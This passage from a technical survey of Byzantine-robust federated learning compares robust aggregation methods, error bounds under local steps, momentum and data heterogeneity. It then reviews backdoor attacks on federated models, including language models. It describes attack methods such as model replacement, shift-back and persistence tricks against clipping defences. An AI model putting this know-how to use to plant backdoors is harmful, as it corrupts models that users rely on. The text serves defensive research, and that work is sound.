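Stale momentum is a more basic problem when n is large. Allouah and colleagues had already objected to robust methods that reuse a client's earlier gradients, because a phone may take part in too few rounds to build up a useful record. DeMoA makes this worse because it starts every stored vector at zero. With a million phones and 1,000 per round, 61% of the stored vectors are still zero after 500 rounds. More than half of the values for every parameter are then zero, so if the server uses the median, the model would not move until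 about round 690. DeMoA also needs as much server memory as FedVARP, which means terabytes for a million phones.

As analysed and tested, DeMoA uses one gradient per client per round (K = 1), so it lacks the communication savings of local steps. Its guarantee does not cover FedAvg with K > 1.

### Limiting the damage of a bad round

Malinovsky and colleagues accept that attackers will sometimes be a majority of the clients sampled in a round, and limit the damage they can do when that happens. Their algorithm, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, keeps a running estimate $g$ of the shared gradient and moves the model in the opposite direction. After each move, from $x^t$ to $x^{t+1}$, the server updates $g$.

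1. In most rounds, the server samples S clients. Each computes how much its gradient has changed between $x^t$ and $x^{t+1}$, using the same examples at both points.
2. The server clips every reported change: if the vector is longer than $2L\|x^{t+1}-x^t\|$, the server shortens it to that length.
3. It adds the robust average of the clipped changes to g.
4. With a small probability $p_{\text{full}}$, a larger group of clients instead computes gradients on all their data, and the server replaces g with the robust average of these.

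If the loss on every example is smooth with constant L, an honest client's change has norm at most $L\|x^{t+1}-x^t\|$, so clipping does not alter it. Even if every sampled client is an attacker, they can alter g by at most a constant times the clipping length. Step 4 then removes any accumulated error.

The occasional large rounds need many clients, because the theory requires the attackers to be within the rule's tolerance even if all b of them are in the larger group. If the rule tolerates 40% attackers and 100,000 of a million phones are attackers, the group must have at least 250,000 phones. The step size must also be smaller, roughly in proportion to $p_{\text{full}}$, whenever attackers could be a majority.

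Allouah and colleagues object to the lasting error, which is of order $(b/n)\,\zeta^2/p_{\text{full}}$. To keep computation comparable to SGD, $p_{\text{full}}$ has to be about one over the number of examples per client. With 600 images per client, as in the original MNIST experiments, the factor $1/p_{\text{full}}$ makes the bound 600 times as large. Larger batches in step 1 allow a larger $p_{\text{full}}$ but require more computation per round. Otsuka and colleagues add that full gradients and large batches are inefficient for training deep networks.

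Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method against an attack they named shift-back. Attackers behave honestly until they have a majority in a round, then send the difference between the initial model and the current one to pull training back to its start. In a logistic regression with 15 honest clients and five attackers, the server sampled four clients per round. Attackers have a majority in only about 3% of such rounds, but without clipping the model stayed near its starting point. With clipping, it converged to the exact solution. All clients had the same data, so heterogeneity caused no lasting error.

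For neural networks, they propose a simpler version without step 4. The server clips the difference between each client's gradient, or momentum, and the previous estimate g. On non-IID MNIST digits with 20 clients, five of them attackers, neither of the two robust rules they tested withstood the shift-back attack without clipping. Under the other attacks, both rules did at least as well with clipping as without it. This version avoids the full gradients that Otsuka and colleagues object to, but it has no convergence proof. In Otsuka and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, it usually survived the rounds with attacker majorities but was less accurate than DeMoA, and it sometimes failed on non-IID data. They attribute the lower accuracy to clipping, which also shortens honest updates if the limit is too tight.

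### Checking updates against trusted data

A server with some trustworthy data of its own can judge updates without relying on a majority. *Bant*, a 2026 method from Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, gives the server a small trial dataset and weights each client's update by a trust score. In each round, the server calculates how much each update would reduce the loss on the trial data if applied alone. A client's trust score combines its share of the total reduction with its previous score, so one unlucky batch does not ruin an honest client's score. The server ignores any update that would increase the trial loss.

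The guarantee requires only one honest client in each round. If 10% of clients are attackers and the server samples ten per round (S = 10), the probability that all ten are attackers is one in ten billion, so sampling is very unlikely to violate this condition. The server scores only the clients participating in the round, and the theory also covers local steps.

Molodtsov and colleagues tested the method with five hospitals that trained a network to find heart abnormalities in electrocardiograms. The trial set had 100 recordings from a public dataset. The table gives the F1 score for atrial fibrillation. F1 combines the share of cases the network finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. In the first attack, three of the five hospitals sent random gradients. In the second, four sent the honest average with its sign reversed and its length halved.

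| Method | No attack | Random gradients, 3 of 5 | Reversed average, 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, no defence | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Centred clipping with mixing | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| FLTrust | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Bant | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Rules that need an honest majority could not be expected to work here. FLTrust's failure is more informative because it is an earlier trust-score method that also uses server-held data.

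In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the server gets a reference direction by training on a small vetted dataset for the same number of local steps as the clients. It then rescales each client's update and turns it towards that direction, more strongly if the two differ. The convergence proof covers client sampling and local steps, and it relaxes the usual limit on the share of attackers.

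The weak point of all these methods is the trusted data. Molodtsov and colleagues criticise several earlier methods for requiring a representative sample of all clients' data, which they consider unrealistic and at odds with the privacy federated learning is meant to provide. Their own method needs less, but its error bound contains a lasting term equal to three times the heterogeneity between honest clients, plus an error that shrinks as the trial set grows. The heterogeneity term does not shrink when there are fewer attackers, whereas FedRo's corresponding term is proportional to the share of attackers it has to tolerate. FedRo's guarantee is therefore better when attackers are rare and the sample is large.

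A public set of electrocardiograms may resemble the recordings of most hospitals, but one for phone keyboards would have to cover every language and style that people type in. If it left out a language, an honest update that improved the model for speakers of that language could increase the trial loss, so the server would ignore it. Robust averaging can have a similar effect without any trial data. Allouah and colleagues warn that a rule that filters out outliers may also discard updates from honest minorities.

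## How local steps change what robust averaging can tolerate

If the server samples enough clients, the number of attackers in each round stays within what its robust averaging rule can tolerate. Those attackers can still do damage by sending updates that look honest. The amount of damage depends on how much the honest updates differ from one another, which depends partly on the number of local steps K.

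### Honest disagreement as cover

Suppose eight honest clients send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for one parameter, so their average is 1. Two attackers each send 0.7. A trimmed mean that drops the two lowest and two highest values returns 0.92. The result would be the same if the attackers sent −100, but the server could then identify them. It can't identify them by a value of 0.7, because an honest client sent that value too.

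Now suppose the honest values are ten times as spread out, from −2 to 4, but still average 1. If both attackers send −2, the trimmed mean is 0.17, so the error also grows tenfold, from 0.083 to 0.83. As training approaches an optimum, the honest average shrinks towards zero but the spread does not. Eventually the attackers' shift cancels the remaining progress, so robust averaging leaves a lasting error.

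The criterion from the previous section limits the squared error to $\kappa_{\text{rob}}$ times the mean squared distance of the honest updates from their average. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) cites a proof that no rule can have a $\kappa_{\text{rob}}$ below $\hat b/(S-2\hat b)$. This minimum is 2.75 for FedRo's tolerance of 11 attackers in a sample of 26, 0.54 for 26 in 100, and 0.28 for 66 in 369. Small samples therefore reduce accuracy more than the tolerated share of attackers alone suggests, because the minimum rises steeply as that share approaches one half.

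### What the spread consists of

A client's update is −η times the sum of K gradients. Dividing it by −ηK gives an average gradient, which makes updates with different K comparable. For small ηLK, the mean squared distance between the honest clients' average gradients and their mean is at most roughly

$$\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{K}}_{\text{gradient noise}}+\underbrace{\zeta^2}_{\text{heterogeneity}}+\underbrace{C(\eta LK)^2\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\zeta^2\Big)}_{\text{drift}}$$

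for some constant C. The noise part shrinks with K because the errors of K batches partly cancel. The heterogeneity part does not shrink, because a client's data push its model in much the same direction at every step. Drift adds to both, since clients that have moved apart compute their later gradients at different points.

How fast drift grows depends on the step size η. Suppose two clients' losses both have curvature −L, as a neural network's loss can, and their gradients differ by a constant. Each local step then multiplies the existing gap between their models by 1 + ηL and adds a constant amount. With ηL = 0.1, this compounding makes the gap 1.6 times as large after ten steps, and 23 times as large after fifty, as the constant difference alone would. If η is at most 1/(16LK), compounding adds no more than about 3% for any number of local steps K.

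### Two guarantees that disagree about K

Data and Diggavi (2021), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional SGD with Local Iterations on Heterogeneous Data*, gave what they believed to be the first non-trivial guarantee for local steps under attack. Their server finds the direction in which the updates vary most, reduces the weight of updates that lie far out along it, and repeats this until no direction has too much variation. They argue that a median or trimmed mean, which treats each parameter separately, has an error that grows with the square root of the number of parameters. If attackers make up less than a third of every sample, the squared gradient under their method falls to a level of order

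$$K\,(\sigma^2+\zeta^2),$$

leaving out factors for batch size, model size and the share of attackers. More local steps therefore make the guarantee worse.

Allouah and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for FedRo. With a rule such as the trimmed mean, the lasting error is of order

$$\frac{\hat b}{S}\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\zeta^2\Big),$$

which falls as K rises. For σ² = 10, ζ² = 1 and K = 100, the expression in brackets is 1.1, while K(σ² + ζ²) is 1,100.

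Step sizes explain only part of the disagreement. Both analyses make the local step size η proportional to 1/K, but Data and Diggavi fix it at 1/(8KL) regardless of the run's length. Allouah and colleagues use smaller steps for longer runs, so the errors from sampling, drift and ordinary noise vanish as runs get longer, leaving only the error caused by attackers. Data and Diggavi also let the server choose clients arbitrarily, which can cause participation bias. These differences explain why Data and Diggavi's bound leaves an error even without attackers, but not why that error grows with K.

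The growth comes from two steps in the proof, which Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning*, set out in full.

1. They bound the noise in a sum of K gradients by K²σ², as if all K errors pointed the same way. Each batch's error averages to zero whatever happened in earlier steps, so the true order is Kσ² when η is small. This is the order that Allouah and colleagues use.
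2. They follow the model one local step at a time and charge the robust rule's error for the entire round to the last step. For strongly convex losses, the heterogeneity part of that error then enters as about ηK²ζ²/μ. If they had treated the round as a single step of length ηK, it would enter as ηKζ²/μ, which is K times smaller.

The proof loses a factor of K on the noise part in both places and on the heterogeneity part only in the second. Removing these factors turns K(σ² + ζ²) into σ²/K + ζ², which agrees with Allouah and colleagues. The growth with K therefore seems to come from a weakness in the proof rather than from local steps. Data and Diggavi's experiments do not test this, because they all used K = 7. With 25 attackers among 200 clients, their filter beat the trimmed mean, the median and an older rule called Krum under all six attacks they tried on MNIST.

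### The floor that heterogeneity leaves

The table shows values of the second guarantee for σ² = 10 and ζ² = 1. The last column uses the constants from Allouah and colleagues' theorem, where the lasting error is $165\,\kappa_{\text{rob}}(\sigma^2/K+6\zeta^2)$.

| K | Noise, σ²/K | Heterogeneity, ζ² | Sum | σ²/K + 6ζ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 16 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 6.1 |
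| no limit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The first ten steps remove most of the error that local steps can remove, and the next ninety remove little. The improvement again levels off around K = σ²/ζ², beyond which local steps stop helping against sampling noise. With the theorem's constants, the total improvement is a factor of 2.7 instead of 11. The factor of 165 also makes the bound too loose to predict the size of the error in a real run.

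### A larger batch gives the same protection

When η is proportional to 1/K, a client's model moves about as far in 100 local steps as in one. The theorem does not guarantee faster progress with more local steps. The part of its bound that falls with training is 5F/(hT), where F is the initial loss minus the lowest possible loss and h is the total step size of a round. The theorem limits h to 1/(36L) for every K.

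More local steps give each client more gradients to average, but a client could instead use all K batches to compute a single gradient at the shared model. Its noise would still be σ²/K and its heterogeneity still ζ², but it would have no drift. Setting K = 1 in the theorem and replacing σ² by σ²/K leaves the attackers' term unchanged and removes the drift terms. The guarantee therefore gives no reason to prefer local steps to a large batch. This is unsurprising because the proof does not assume that clients have similar curvature, the condition under which local steps beat a large batch without attackers.

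If the engineer raises K without reducing η, the theorem applies only up to K = 1/(16Lη). Up to that limit, its drift term grows roughly as K² but reaches only about 0.05 ζ². Beyond the limit there is no guarantee, and noise averaging also becomes less effective. For clients with losses of the form ½(x − u)², each with its own optimum u, and η = 0.1, the noise in a client's update, divided by the squared fraction of the distance to its optimum that it covers, falls from σ² at K = 1 to 0.11 σ² at K = 10. It never falls below 0.053 σ², because once a client is close to its optimum, new steps add as much noise as they average away. With η = 0.1/K, the noise by the same measure would be about 0.01 σ² at K = 100.

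Long local paths can also make the honest clients' average wrong. In the drift section's example, with η = 0.1 and K = 10, training with only honest clients settled at 6.04 instead of 8. A robust rule that recovered their average exactly would also settle at 6.04.

### Experiments with local steps under attack

Allouah and colleagues varied K from 5 to 35 with η proportional to 1/K. They used 150 clients, with 30 attackers on FEMNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10, and four known attacks:

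- **Sign flipping:** attackers send updates with the sign reversed.
- **Fall of Empires:** attackers send a negative multiple of the honest average.
- **A Little Is Enough:** attackers send the small, consistent shifts described in the previous section.
- **Mimic:** all attackers copy one honest client, which gives that client's data too much influence.

On both datasets, more local steps improved accuracy against the stronger attacks. This agrees with the theory, but clients computed seven times as many gradients per round at K = 35 as at K = 5. A batch seven times as large might have produced the same gain.

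More recent tests are scarce. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) varied the number of local epochs from 2 to 10 on MNIST. Its defence was ranking-based federated learning, in which clients send a ranking of the network's connections by importance instead of numerical updates. The attack did slightly less damage as the number of epochs grew, but accuracy without an attack also fell. The paper attributes the smaller damage to this fall, which left less accuracy to lose. The result is weak evidence about FedAvg with robust averaging, where clients send different information and the server combines it differently.

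The theory also covers only the training loss, and attackers may do more harm to a model's performance on new data. *Generalization under Byzantine & Poisoning Attacks* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the loss on any example can change when one honest training example changes. A large change means the model may generalise poorly. For convex losses and one gradient per round, attackers who can only corrupt their own data add a term proportional to $b/(n-b)$. For attackers who can send anything, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{b/(n-2b)}$. With 20% attackers, these expressions are 0.25 and 0.58. In a numerical test, a specially designed Byzantine attack also caused worse generalisation than the best data-poisoning attack.

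### Reducing noise with momentum

Momentum, which DeMoA uses, averages a client's gradients across rounds. In its standard form, a client updates its running average $m_i$ in each round by

$$m_i\leftarrow\beta m_i+(1-\beta)\,g_i(x^t).$$

If the model moves slowly, the noise variance of $m_i$ settles at σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β). With β = 0.9 this is σ²/19, the same as averaging 19 batches, although the client computes only one per round. The lower variance limits the A Little Is Enough attack, which keeps malicious updates within the spread of honest ones.

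Ruan and colleagues calculate the benefit for K = 1 with every client taking part. They let heterogeneity grow with the global gradient, up to $\zeta^2+\psi^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. Without momentum, the lasting error is of order

$$\frac{\kappa_{\text{rob}}\,(\sigma^2+\zeta^2)}{1-\kappa_{\text{rob}}\psi^2}.$$

Momentum removes σ² from this expression, provided β approaches 1 as the step size shrinks. Matching lower bounds show that the ζ² part is unavoidable with or without momentum. The denominator also limits how many attackers the guarantee can cover. The two clients in the first section's example needed ψ² = ½, so the guarantee fails once $\kappa_{\text{rob}}$ reaches 2. A rule that tolerates 11 attackers in 26 has a $\kappa_{\text{rob}}$ of at least 2.75, which is too high for this example.

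A server cannot remove the noise part if it ignores who sent each update and what they sent before. Ruan and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi that aggregation methods without this memory must leave an error of order (b/n)σ² in the worst case. Allouah and colleagues add that the result extends easily to local steps, with σ²/K in place of σ². *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), which applies robust averaging to momentum in the Muon optimiser, cautions that these lower bounds do not mean that methods without memory fail on every problem.

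Momentum works better for hospitals than for phones, which participate too rarely to build up a useful average. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether another method could remove the part due to noise for such clients. Local steps and larger batches reduce it, even for a phone that participates only once.

Variance reduction is another option. Clients can report changes in their gradients, as in Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, and most of the noise then cancels if successive models are close.

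### When clients' data differ

None of these methods removes ζ². With accurate control variates, SCAFFOLD makes all honest clients follow nearly the same direction. But the server has to compute the shared control variate c from vectors that clients send, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that attackers could corrupt c. Robustly averaging those vectors would not solve the problem, because honest clients' vectors differ as much as their gradients do.

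A robust rule can fail even without an attack when clients' data differ. Suppose six of ten honest clients send 0 for some parameter and four send 5, perhaps because only those four have examples of one class. The average is 2, but the median is 0, so the model learns nothing from the four. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022) found that existing rules can fail badly on realistic data under very simple attacks, and sometimes without any attack.

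Its remedy, bucketing, averages the updates in small random groups before the server applies the rule. If the server pairs the ten clients at random and takes the median of the five pair averages, the result is 2.5 in 95% of pairings and 0 in the rest. Nearest-neighbour mixing has the same purpose but groups similar updates. With bucketing, however, one attacker contaminates its whole group, so ten attackers among 100 clients can affect ten of the 50 pairs, which doubles the contaminated share from 10% to 20%.

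### Honest clients whose updates look like outliers

A higher tolerance protects against more attackers but discards more honest information. The server's trimmed mean of the same ten updates depends on the tolerance as follows.

| Tolerance $\hat b$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (true average 2) | 2 | 1.88 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0 |

*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) reports, from both theory and experiments, that a rule that tolerates more attackers can perform worse when there are few or none. Client sampling makes this worse because the tolerance has to cover rounds that happen to include unusually many attackers. Suppose FedRo tolerates 11 attackers among 26 clients, as before. If 11 of the 26 are honest speakers of a minority language whose updates all raise some parameter, and the other 15 leave it unchanged,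 the trimmed mean does not move it. With 369 clients and a tolerance of 66, a group can lose all its influence in this way only if it makes up less than about 18% of the sample.

Reducing the noise can increase this bias. Suppose 40% of a very large sample of honest clients have a true value of 5 and the rest have 0, and each update also has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10. The two groups overlap almost completely, and the median is 1.99, very close to the true average of 2. Averaging 100 gradients per client reduces the standard deviation to 1, which separates the groups and lowers the median to 0.97, roughly halving the minority's influence. The guarantee still improves with K because it limits the worst case.

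Methods that pull updates towards a common direction have a similar tradeoff. In DRAG, the version of Xiao and colleagues' algorithm not designed to resist attacks, the reference direction is a running average of past updates. At the strongest setting, if a client's update is at right angles to the reference, the client instead sends a vector of the same length in the reference direction. This reduces drift and makes honest updates more alike, but it also erases from the update whatever was unusual about that client's data.

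## Backdoors planted through occasional participation

A backdoor changes a model's output only on inputs that the attacker has chosen and leaves its ordinary accuracy intact, whereas random or reversed updates make the model worse at everything. For example, a phone keyboard with a backdoor might complete "my favourite restaurant is" with the name of a particular restaurant, or an image classifier might label cars with a racing stripe as birds. The guarantees for robust averaging do not rule out backdoors because they concern the average loss, and a model with a low average loss can still be wrong on a handful of inputs.

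Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, consider attacks on overall accuracy easier to detect than backdoors. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, reply that a small loss of accuracy can also go unnoticed, because a company whose model reaches 80% cannot know that it would have reached 85% without an attack.

Attackers also differ in how much of a client they control. In data poisoning, the client runs the normal algorithm on false examples. In update poisoning, the attacker has broken into the client's software and can send any vector. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) compared the two on a word-prediction task with about 80,000 clients. With manipulated updates, eight clients were enough to make the model give the attacker's output on half of the chosen inputs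 (a backdoor accuracy of 50%). For data poisoning, the paper's introduction gives a figure of 400 clients, but its results section gives 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000. By either figure, data poisoning needs at least 50 times as many clients as update poisoning.

### How client sampling sets the pace

The server normally gives each update a weight of 1/S in the average. If it does not limit the length of updates, an attacker can compensate by sending a longer one, and participating once is enough to plant a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. Its success does not depend on S, whereas data poisoning becomes much less effective as S grows.

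Now suppose the server shortens every update to a length of at most R, a defence known as norm clipping. If a round contains a attackers, they can shift the average by at most aR/S. A uniform sample contains Sb/n attackers on average, so the mean shift per round is at most

$$\eta_s\cdot\frac1S\cdot\frac{Sb}{n}\cdot R=\eta_s R\,\frac bn .$$

The total shift an attacker can cause over many rounds does not depend, on average, on S, the number of clients sampled per round. If an attacker holds one of 1,000 clients and S = 10, the server draws that client about once in 100 rounds, and the client can then shift the model by R/10 (with $\eta_s=1$). With S = 100, the server draws it about once in 10 rounds, and it can shift the model by R/100 each time. The total over 100 rounds averages R/10 in both cases, but a larger S divides it into smaller, more frequent shifts. The client is also drawn at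 irregular intervals. With S = 10, it has a 37% chance of waiting more than 100 rounds and a 5% chance of waiting more than 300.

This calculation assumes equal weights. If the server weights updates by the amount of data each client claims to have, a client that claims 100 times as much as each of nine others gets 92% of the total weight. Shejwalkar and colleagues accordingly find that limiting each client's dataset size is a highly effective defence against data poisoning.

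### Local steps help both sides

Between the attacker's appearances, honest clients keep training and tend to erase the backdoor. Suppose the backdoor is encoded in one parameter, and the honest clients' optima for that parameter average to zero. As in the earlier examples with equal curvature, each client covers a fraction $c=1-(1-\eta)^K$ of the distance to its own optimum, so an honest round multiplies the parameter by 1 − c on average. With η = 0.1, 90% of its value remains after one round if K = 1, and 35% if K = 10. Even with K = 1, only about 0.003% remains after 99 honest rounds.

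More local steps also let the attacker send a larger update, because the limit R has to let honest updates through and these get longer as K grows. If honest clients are typically a distance D from their own optima, their updates have length cD, so the server can set R = cD. With S = 10, one malicious update then shifts the parameter by 0.01 D if K = 1 and by 0.065 D if K = 10. After two honest rounds, about 0.008 D is left in both cases, and from then on the backdoor fades faster with K = 10. Longer local training therefore makes the backdoor stronger at first but shorter-lived. Uneven data increase D and force the server to loosen the limit.

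The example assumes that training on honest clients' data moves the parameter back after the attacker shifts it. If the attacker chooses inputs so rare that no honest client has any, honest training may barely move it back, and the attacker's occasional shifts can add up.

### What the early experiments found

The foundational backdoor experiments differed widely in the share of attackers and in when they participated. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) studied backdoors on rare inputs, and *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) studied how to make a backdoor last. The table gives one setting from each paper.

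| Study | Task | n | S | Attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Word prediction | 83,293 | 100 | One client, in one round | Near 100% backdoor accuracy at once, still effective after 20 rounds |
| Sun and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 3,383 | 30 | 3.3% or 0.33% of clients | Much weaker below 1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Photographs | 200 | 10 | 0.5% to 5% of clients | Slower with fewer attackers, but the backdoor still gets in |
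| Zhang and colleagues | Word prediction | 8,000 | 10 | One client per round, for 40 rounds | Above 50% for 17 rounds, or 70 with their method |

In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, backdoors planted very early in training disappeared quickly, because the model was still learning common patterns and the averaged honest update was large. Backdoors planted near convergence tended to last, since honest updates by then mostly cancelled each other. How long a backdoor lasted also depended on the input that triggered it. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, made up 94% of the model's parameters, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. A backdoor tied to a rare phrase can therefore survive many rounds in which no honest client changes the relevant embeddings.

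Sun and colleagues gave some honest clients correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs, which makes the attack harder. They also compared random sampling with a fixed schedule, in which one attacker took part every round when 3.3% of clients were attackers and every tenth round when 0.33% were. The attack was similarly effective in both cases, but slightly more so with the fixed schedule.

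Wang and colleagues chose inputs that clients were unlikely to have, such as photographs of one airline's planes, which the backdoored model labelled as trucks. When 0.5% of clients were attackers, the server sampled one about once every 20 rounds, which slowed the attack but did not stop it. The backdoor was weaker but still fairly effective when honest clients held half of these photographs with correct labels. The paper also proves that if tiny changes to the inputs can fool a network, then under certain conditions a small change to the parameters of one layer creates a backdoor. The proof shows only that such parameters exist, and an attacker who is sampled occasionally may be unable to steer training to them.

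Zhang and colleagues made backdoors last longer by confining them to parameters that updates from honest clients seldom change. In a test with S = 100, backdoor accuracy stayed above 50% for 154 rounds with their method and 56 without it. Both figures are higher than with S = 10, but the attack also lasted 150 rounds instead of 40, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of S.

They describe their attacker as weak because it supplied only 40 of up to 22,000 updates, about 0.2%, but those 40 came in consecutive rounds. If an attacker controlled 0.2% of clients and the server sampled S = 10 clients at random each round, a malicious update would arrive once every 50 rounds on average. To average one per round, the attacker would need to control 10% of all clients. The experiment shows how long a backdoor can last once planted, but gives little evidence that so small a share of randomly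 sampled clients could plant it.

### Honest clients' settings affect persistence

How quickly a backdoor fades depends on the training settings of honest clients, which attack papers have often chosen arbitrarily. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) reviewed 15 attack papers and found that honest clients nearly always trained for two local epochs, while attackers trained for anywhere from one to 15. In the original test of the A3FL attack, the honest clients' step size dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame held it at 0.02, the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79%, although ordinary accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%.

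They then tested four recent attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10 of 100 clients participating in each round and attackers making up 10% of clients. The attack lasted 200 rounds, and honest training continued for another 4,000. Raising the honest clients' step size from 0.05 to 0.5 reduced the highest backdoor accuracy by 4 percentage points for A3FL and by 32 to 52 points for the other three attacks. Backdoor lifespans fell by 87% to 100%. Raising it only to 0.2 still made the model considerably more resistant and left ordinary accuracy about the same.

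This conflicts with the usual advice for convergence. Engineers reduce the step size late in training to limit drift bias and sampling noise, but smaller steps by honest clients also let a backdoor planted late last longer. Lachnit and Karame list the number of local epochs among the settings that matter. In the one-parameter example, η and K both affect erasure through c, so halving either slows erasure.

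Fine-tuning on clients' text starts with a language model that has already learned the common patterns. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoors lasted longest in roughly this condition. Direct evidence on backdoors in this setting is limited. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on ten tasks, including word prediction with GPT-2, a language model of 120 million parameters, and it made backdoors last two to five times as long in most cases. The model that volunteers trained over the open internet, described in the section on large batches, has 600 times as many parameters. In such a run, nearly every participant contributes to every round, so an attacker would not have to wait for the server to select it.

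### How many clients an attacker could really control

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that research on poisoning assumes unrealistically powerful attackers. They consider control of at most 0.1% of clients realistic for data poisoning, and 0.01% for update poisoning, which requires breaking into each device. Earlier papers on untargeted attacks assumed 20% to 50%. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. Even 0.01% would be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at their estimate of $25 each, not counting the engineers to run them. Such a team could make money more easily by stealing passwords. An insider who controlled a tenth of the clients would probably control the server as well. Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider update poisoning unlikely among banks and hospitals, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain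 the software.

Their experiments support this only in part. With plain averaging, manipulated updates from 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy on the FEMNIST character dataset from 83.4% to 73.4%. They describe plain averaging as highly robust, but a loss of ten points would matter to users. The support is much stronger when defences are used. Even with 1% attackers, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, and norm clipping worked as well as more elaborate rules.

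As Zhang and colleagues point out, all of these attacks targeted overall accuracy, so the experiments do not test backdoors. Sun and colleagues' results partly fill this gap. When 3.3% of clients were attackers, clipping updates at length 3 stopped the backdoor, although attackers could still shift the model by an average of 0.1 per round. If only 0.01% were attackers, the limit would have to be 1,000 to allow the same average shift.

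The case for taking backdoors seriously is that they can target inputs that honest training does not correct. If nothing erases the backdoor, the attackers' updates can add up to $\eta_sTRb/n$. With 0.01% attackers, 10,000 rounds and $\eta_s=1$, this is R, the length of a single clipped update. That might be enough for a rare input that needs only a small change, but none of these experiments combines norm clipping, rare inputs and randomly sampled attackers at 0.01%. The smallest share of attackers that Wang and colleagues tested was 0.5%.

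Some recent papers have moved towards more realistic tests. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, mainly uses random sampling because it is more practical, and continues training for 300 rounds after the attack to measure persistence. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement less realistic and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade over later rounds. By contrast, *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tests attacker shares of 10%, 15% and 25%, and describes the backdoors as effectively irreversible under standard aggregation once the share passes a small threshold. Its smallest share is 100 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical even for data poisoning. Lachnit and Karame's results suggest that persistence also depends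 on the honest step size.

### Who is affected when data are uneven

An average success rate can hide severe harm to a few clients. In *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) measured backdoor success separately for each client's local model. They used 5,600 clients with short texts and 3,400 with handwritten characters, sampled 1% of clients per round, and let attackers control 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of clients. At 0.5%, 28 of the 5,600 text clients are attackers, and a round contains 0.28 attackers on average. All the attackers push towards the same backdoored model, while honest updates point in different directions and partly cancel.

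On the handwritten characters, in a test with clipping and noise, the attack succeeded as follows.

| Honest clients | Backdoor success | Similarity to the attackers' data |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-hit 1% | 98% | 0.95 |
| Rest of the top quarter | 67% | 0.91 |
| Second quarter | 58% | 0.90 |
| Bottom half | 32% | 0.85 |

The attack's average success rate over all clients is about 47%. Clients whose mix of labels resembled the attackers' data were the most vulnerable, which Lai and colleagues attribute to these clients' updates pointing in similar directions to the attackers' updates. Lai and colleagues ranked clients partly by the attack's success, so the top group would look more vulnerable than average even if chance caused all the differences. But with roughly 36 test images per client, chance would typically move a client's result by about eight points, much less than the gap between 98%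 and 32%.

The link to uneven data is weaker than the paper suggests. In one comparison, average success was 83% with the most uneven data and 80% with nearly even data. The paper also derives a minimum share of attackers, which falls as honest updates spread out. When the angle β between an honest update and the direction directly opposite the attackers' push is 80°, the formula gives a minimum of 2.6% under the paper's usual settings. But the proof replaces the cosine of β with a short approximation that is poor near 90°. With the exact cosine, the minimum is 15%.

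The experiments do not depend on this formula. When 0.5% of clients were attackers, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time for 15% of honest clients, despite robust training methods. That share of attackers is 50 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for manipulated updates, and the smallest share tested was 10 times their figure.

### Norm limits, noise and inspection

Norm clipping takes little computation and is often effective. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, each client took about 25 local steps, and 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2 in most rounds. A limit of 3 therefore stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to the model weakened the backdoor. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping reduced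 backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26%, and a tighter limit with noise reduced it to 16%. On word prediction, clipping alone left backdoor accuracy at 60% to 70%.

The limit has to suit the number of clients per round as well as the length of honest updates. With 1,000 clients in a round, Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor remained effective under clipping and noise if at least 50 of them (5%) were attackers. If 0.01% of a large population were attackers, the server would need about 500 such rounds to receive 50 malicious updates, and honest training could erase the effects of the earlier ones before the later ones arrived.

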